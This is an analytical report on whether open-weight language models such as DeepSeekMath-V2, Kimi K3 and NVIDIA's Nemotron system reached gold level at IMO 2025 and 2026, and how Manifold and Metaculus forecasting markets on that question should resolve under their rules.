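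DeepSeek published Speciale's weights too. Yang and colleagues call it an open-weight model, and they used it to write training data and grade proofs. Speciale revised its IMO proofs in a loop like DeepSeekMath-V2's, until it gave itself a perfect score or reached the maximum number of revisions. Liu and colleagues said they used no tools or internet access and kept to the contest's time limits. They didn't say who graded the proofs, and contamination was just as possible as before.

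### Checks by outsiders

Yang and colleagues regraded the ProofBench solutions DeepSeek had released, using Speciale to grade each proof 64 times. The average on the advanced set was 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from DeepSeek's human graders. When the team instead gave a proof zero if any of its 64 gradings was zero, the score dropped to 57.7%. This suggests that DeepSeek's graders were not especially generous. But the team chose the stricter rule because it came closer to the human score, and the judge was itself a DeepSeek model trained with the same reward method. The regrading also didn't cover the IMO proofs.

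The same team ran DeepSeek's style of search with its own much smaller open-weight model, which has 30 billion parameters, and reported 35 points on IMO 2025. One of the paper's authors, a 2015 IMO gold medallist, graded every solution except problem 2, which the team gave to an AI grader because the algebra was so long. The result is good evidence that the search can get strong results from a modest model, but much weaker evidence about performance on unseen problems, since the contest was eight months old and the model had learned from proofs written by Speciale.

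Dang and colleagues tested the ordinary V3.2 model in a different scaffold. It turns the gaps in a failed proof into separate conjectures and tries to prove or refute each one in a fresh session. V3.2 scored 15.2% on advanced ProofBench in a single call and 66.7% with the scaffold. Both scores came from an automatic grader, so they are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 61.9%.

IMO 2026 was the best test of the method because contamination was not an issue. Moshkov and colleagues officially entered a system that combined three versions of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra in a search based on DeepSeek's. IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and earned one point on each of the other two.

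The system's own verifier and a separate panel of AI judges had each estimated about 32 points, and both gave too much credit for the same two problems. The two-point error did not affect the medal in this case because official graders decided the final score.

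## Whether the markets counted DeepSeek's result, and the 2026 market that followed

When DeepSeek published its result in November 2025, JacobPfau's market was the only one of the Manifold markets on gold described above that could still settle as YES because of it. Traders in that market were betting on whether a publicly available language model would reach gold level before 2026. They put the chance at 16% in mid-July, before the closed models' results, and at 91% by mid-December.

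### JacobPfau's provisional ruling

Bayesian, who ran the market on a perfect score by an open-weight model, asked JacobPfau to count DeepSeek's result. In the Manifold comments, Bayesian argued that DeepSeek had finished pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge amount of text) before the contest, so the model couldn't have learned from solutions that people posted online afterwards. He also thought DeepSeek had obviously not used the 2025 problems for reinforcement learning, since its score on them was a headline result.

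On or about 2 December, JacobPfau replied that the result "very likely" counted, but that he would check the paper and the company's tweets first. He said he would probably disqualify it if DeepSeek had, for example, generated synthetic training problems based on the 2025 ones. It is unclear what his check found or how he settled the market, though traders put the chance of a YES at 91%.

It is also unclear which model he was ruling on. Manifold's automatic summary of his comment names "DeepSeek R1", an older reasoning model, which is almost certainly a mistake. The traders wrote only "deepseek". They may have meant DeepSeekMath-V2, which was then less than a week old, or V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek released in early December with the same claim of 35 points. The case for counting Speciale was slightly better under the rules, because DeepSeek said it had kept to the contest's time limits.

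### DeepSeekMath-V2 against the rules

DeepSeekMath-V2 met JacobPfau's requirement that the public be able to query the model, because anyone could download it and run it on rented hardware. It was also a language model, since it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The rules allowed any scaffold, so the large search that DeepSeek ran on each problem was acceptable.

JacobPfau wanted models to receive the problems as contestants do, in natural language and with any images. DeepSeekMath-V2 reads only text, which was enough in 2025 because all six problems could be stated without images. He also banned internet searches. DeepSeek's paper describes no search tool, which is reasonable evidence that the model didn't use one.

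JacobPfau had to take the remaining two conditions, on contamination and running time, largely on trust. The written rule accepted a past IMO only if the developers claimed that it was not in the training set, or if there was compelling outside evidence of this. DeepSeek makes no such claim in its paper. Bayesian's argument about pretraining doesn't rule out contamination, because the olympiad problems that DeepSeek collected for later training could have included a 2025 problem.

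JacobPfau's reply seems to have reversed the burden of proof. Under his written rule, a model failed if its developers said nothing about contamination and nobody else had good evidence. In his reply, he was inclined to accept the result unless he found signs of contamination. This is sensible when cheating would hurt the developer's reputation, but it is more lenient than the wording people had bet on, and he had promised to make only minimal changes to the criteria after September 2024.

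The time limit was nine hours for six problems. If a system made many calls in parallel, JacobPfau would count its "effective serial run-time", roughly the time taken by the longest chain of dependent calls. DeepSeek gave no running times for DeepSeekMath-V2, but the design of its search allows a rough estimate.

Each round has two steps, because the model must write proofs before it can check them. An opening round and 16 later rounds make 34 steps. If the hardware produces 50 tokens a second for each response, and every step includes a response of the maximum length, about 128,000 tokens, then each step takes about 43 minutes and the full search takes 24 hours. With eight rounds in all, the default Yang and colleagues reported, the search would take about 11 hours.

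These figures are pessimistic. Most responses are probably much shorter than the maximum, and a problem solved in the first round would take less than an hour and a half even with responses of maximum length. DeepSeek could also work on all six problems at once. It could well have finished within nine hours, but it didn't publish enough information to check.

The limit also did little to restrict computing power, though that was JacobPfau's reason for having one. An early commenter on Manifold had estimated that nine hours of serial computation would produce about a million tokens, costing $15 at the time. By Dang and colleagues' upper estimate, DeepSeek's search could use 8,000 times as many tokens on one problem. JacobPfau had considered a fixed budget instead, perhaps $1,000 worth of tokens, but by the same estimate a single hard problem could have cost about $3,000.

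### Too late for the other markets, but perhaps first with the public

DeepSeek's result came too late to count in the other markets. DeepSeekMath-V2 came out four months after the students' exams, and jack required a report within a month of the contest. Lovre required a model that some outsiders could run before the contest began, and RichBran required one that was at least described in a public paper by then.

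DeepSeek's model was arguably the first gold-level system, open or closed, that the public could use. In late November, OpenAI had still not released a configuration capable of gold. Google seems to have limited its gold-level version of Deep Think to selected testers, including some mathematicians, while paying subscribers had a lighter version that performed at bronze level.

Huang and Yang's work weakens this claim, since they had reported five solutions from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro in July, though the original version used hints. Harmonic had also opened a version of Aristotle to outsiders, and by November it may have been strong enough to win gold with proofs in Lean. The passage of DeepSeek's paper that Willison quoted attributes the gold-medal scores to "scaled test-time compute", so to repeat the result, a user would have to run and pay for a large search as well as download the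 weights.

### The Metaculus questions

Two questions on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were also about models that outsiders could use. In December 2024, the median forecast for *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, the month DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2. Only 15 people had taken part, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from June 2025 to August 2026.

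In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the larger question, on an open-source AI, was 7 April 2026. The upper quartile was March 2028, so forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the event would take more than three years. If DeepSeek's claim counts, it happened about four months before the median date.

It is unclear whether Metaculus has accepted the claim or resolved either question. NVIDIA's 30 points at IMO 2026 would be a safer basis for resolving the question on open-source AI, if open weights are enough to qualify, because IMO graders awarded the points and the problems were new. Using that result would put the date in July 2026, three months after the median.

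### The price of a perfect score

Bayesian's market required an open-weight model to score all 42 points at IMO 2026. The price was 46% in August 2025, when Manifold listed only ten traders. It was 40% in February 2026, 41% in March and 43% in April. By then 67 people had traded, and Bayesian had added Ṁ9,000 of liquidity, so one person needed more mana to move the price.

Traders also bet on Bayesian's companion market, which asked whether any AI would get a perfect score. It stood at 70% in August 2025, so the two prices together implied a 66% chance that an open-weight model would manage it if any AI did. The prices in February 2026 implied 65%. DeepSeek had released an open-weight model with a claim to gold between those dates, but traders seem to have thought no better of open models' chances relative to closed ones. (With only ten traders in the first market, the August figure is not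 very reliable.)

Some of the commentary came from bots. One bet NO in the open-weight market and estimated the chance at 20–25%, partly on the false premise that AlphaProof had won gold at IMO 2025 with a score of 28. AlphaProof got that score in 2024, and it was worth silver. The bot later posted a correction on Manifold, noted that DeepSeekMath-V2 and the two closed systems had solved all but one of the 2025 problems, and raised its estimate from 22% to 32%.

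In the companion market, pietrokc and Bayesian disagreed about how long companies should have to report a score. pietrokc wanted the market to close within a week of the contest. He pointed out that companies had announced their 2025 results within days, and he worried that a longer wait would invite contamination, human help or a thousand attempts with one reported success. Bayesian replied that grading takes time, that the IMO might ask companies to let the students have the attention first, and that a company might want to announce after a competitor. He said he was "not this paranoid" about contamination. By February 2026, trading in both markets was due to close on 31 July.

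### RedNote's perfect score

Students sat the 2026 exams in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores about a week later. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, used a model called dots-note-3.0.

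Either score would be enough for the companion market on any AI. RedNote's was also relevant to the open-weight market because the company had promised to release the model. On 22 July, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote would do so "in the near future". Trading was due to close nine days later.

RedNote's score met most of Bayesian's other conditions. The IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exams, and had to submit within a time limit. RedNote said it had allowed no human intervention.

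RedNote had no open-weight dots3 model on 31 July, the closing date. Its AI lab released dots3-note Preview, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 14 August, and the model's page, dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, calls it the first open-weight model in the dots3 family.

The released version also differed from the model that earned the 42 points. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) explained that the lab had used a branch of the model inside an internal scaffold, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Bayesian's rules allowed a private scaffold and theorem-proving software but required "the model completing the task" to be open-weight, and RedNote had released a related model instead. The lab had promised a full technical report within a week of the release but had not published it by 17 August, so outsiders couldn't tell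 how much the two versions differed.

A trader holding YES shares could reply that the rules set no date for releasing the weights. The closing date on Manifold ends trading, and a creator can decide the outcome later. Bayesian had said he would accept late announcements in the companion market. But he meant companies that had a score and were waiting to publish it, whereas RedNote announced its score promptly and kept the weights private. Even a generous deadline would not change the fact that the winning branch was a different model from the preview. On this evidence the market should have resolved NO unless another open-weight model scored 42, but it is unclear how Bayesian resolved it.

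### Kimi K3's extra hours

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did meet the deadline for open weights. When Moonshot AI launched the model in July, it offered access through an app and an API and promised to release the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). It published them on that day, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 TB, more than twice as much as DeepSeekMath-V2's.

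Kimi K3 reportedly scored 42 on the 2026 problems when an outsider ran it, but it spent 491 minutes on one problem. A student has 270 minutes for all three problems in a session. Bayesian allowed parallel reasoning but only as much real time as humans get, so this run broke his rule even if the model worked on every problem at once. The run would have fitted within JacobPfau's limit of 540 minutes for the whole contest if the model worked on the problems in parallel.

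A model's running time depends partly on the hardware and how busy it is. The same computation would have finished within 270 minutes if it had run 1.9 times as fast. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Kimi K3 could solve the problem, but Bayesian's rule limited elapsed time, and the run exceeded that limit by a wide margin. It is also unclear who graded the proofs, and if the grader missed even a small gap, the true score was not perfect.

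### Gold for 12 cents

Kimi K3 got a lower score, 35, in a second test. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, ran it and seven other models on the 2026 problems and described the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose open-weight model, scored 30 for about 12 cents, above the gold cutoff of 29.

| Model | Score on problems 1–6 | Total | Points from complete solutions | Price of the run |
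|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | 35 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | 28 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | 21 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | 30 | 21 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | 30 | 21 | $1.07 |

Each of the three models that scored 30 points solved only three problems completely and got its other nine points from partial credit. Under a rule like Christiano's, which counted only complete solutions, all three would have scored 21. Kimi K3 would have scored 28, one point below the cutoff.

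Cline also ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, whereas a student submits one set of answers. This can easily add a few points. If a model is equally likely to earn 2 or 4 points on a problem, it averages 3. The best of three independent attempts averages 3.75, because the chance of three low scores is only one in eight. Over three such problems the gain is 2.25 points, which is more than V4 Flash's margin above the cutoff. The price of 12 cents covers only the best run, not the other attempts or the work of fixing faults in Cline's software.

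Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, each graded the proofs without being told which model had written them, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled disagreements. They had marking guidelines and reference solutions, which should make them more accurate. But NVIDIA's panel of AI judges overestimated the score of NVIDIA's own system by about two points at the same contest, and an error of that size would lower a score of 30 to silver level.

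Cline's test still supports the claim that cheap open-weight models were close to gold level by the summer of 2026. Cline says the problems were too new to be in the training data. The models' only tool was one for submitting an answer. NVIDIA's officially graded 30 points are stronger evidence of reaching gold level, because its system made only one submission per problem.
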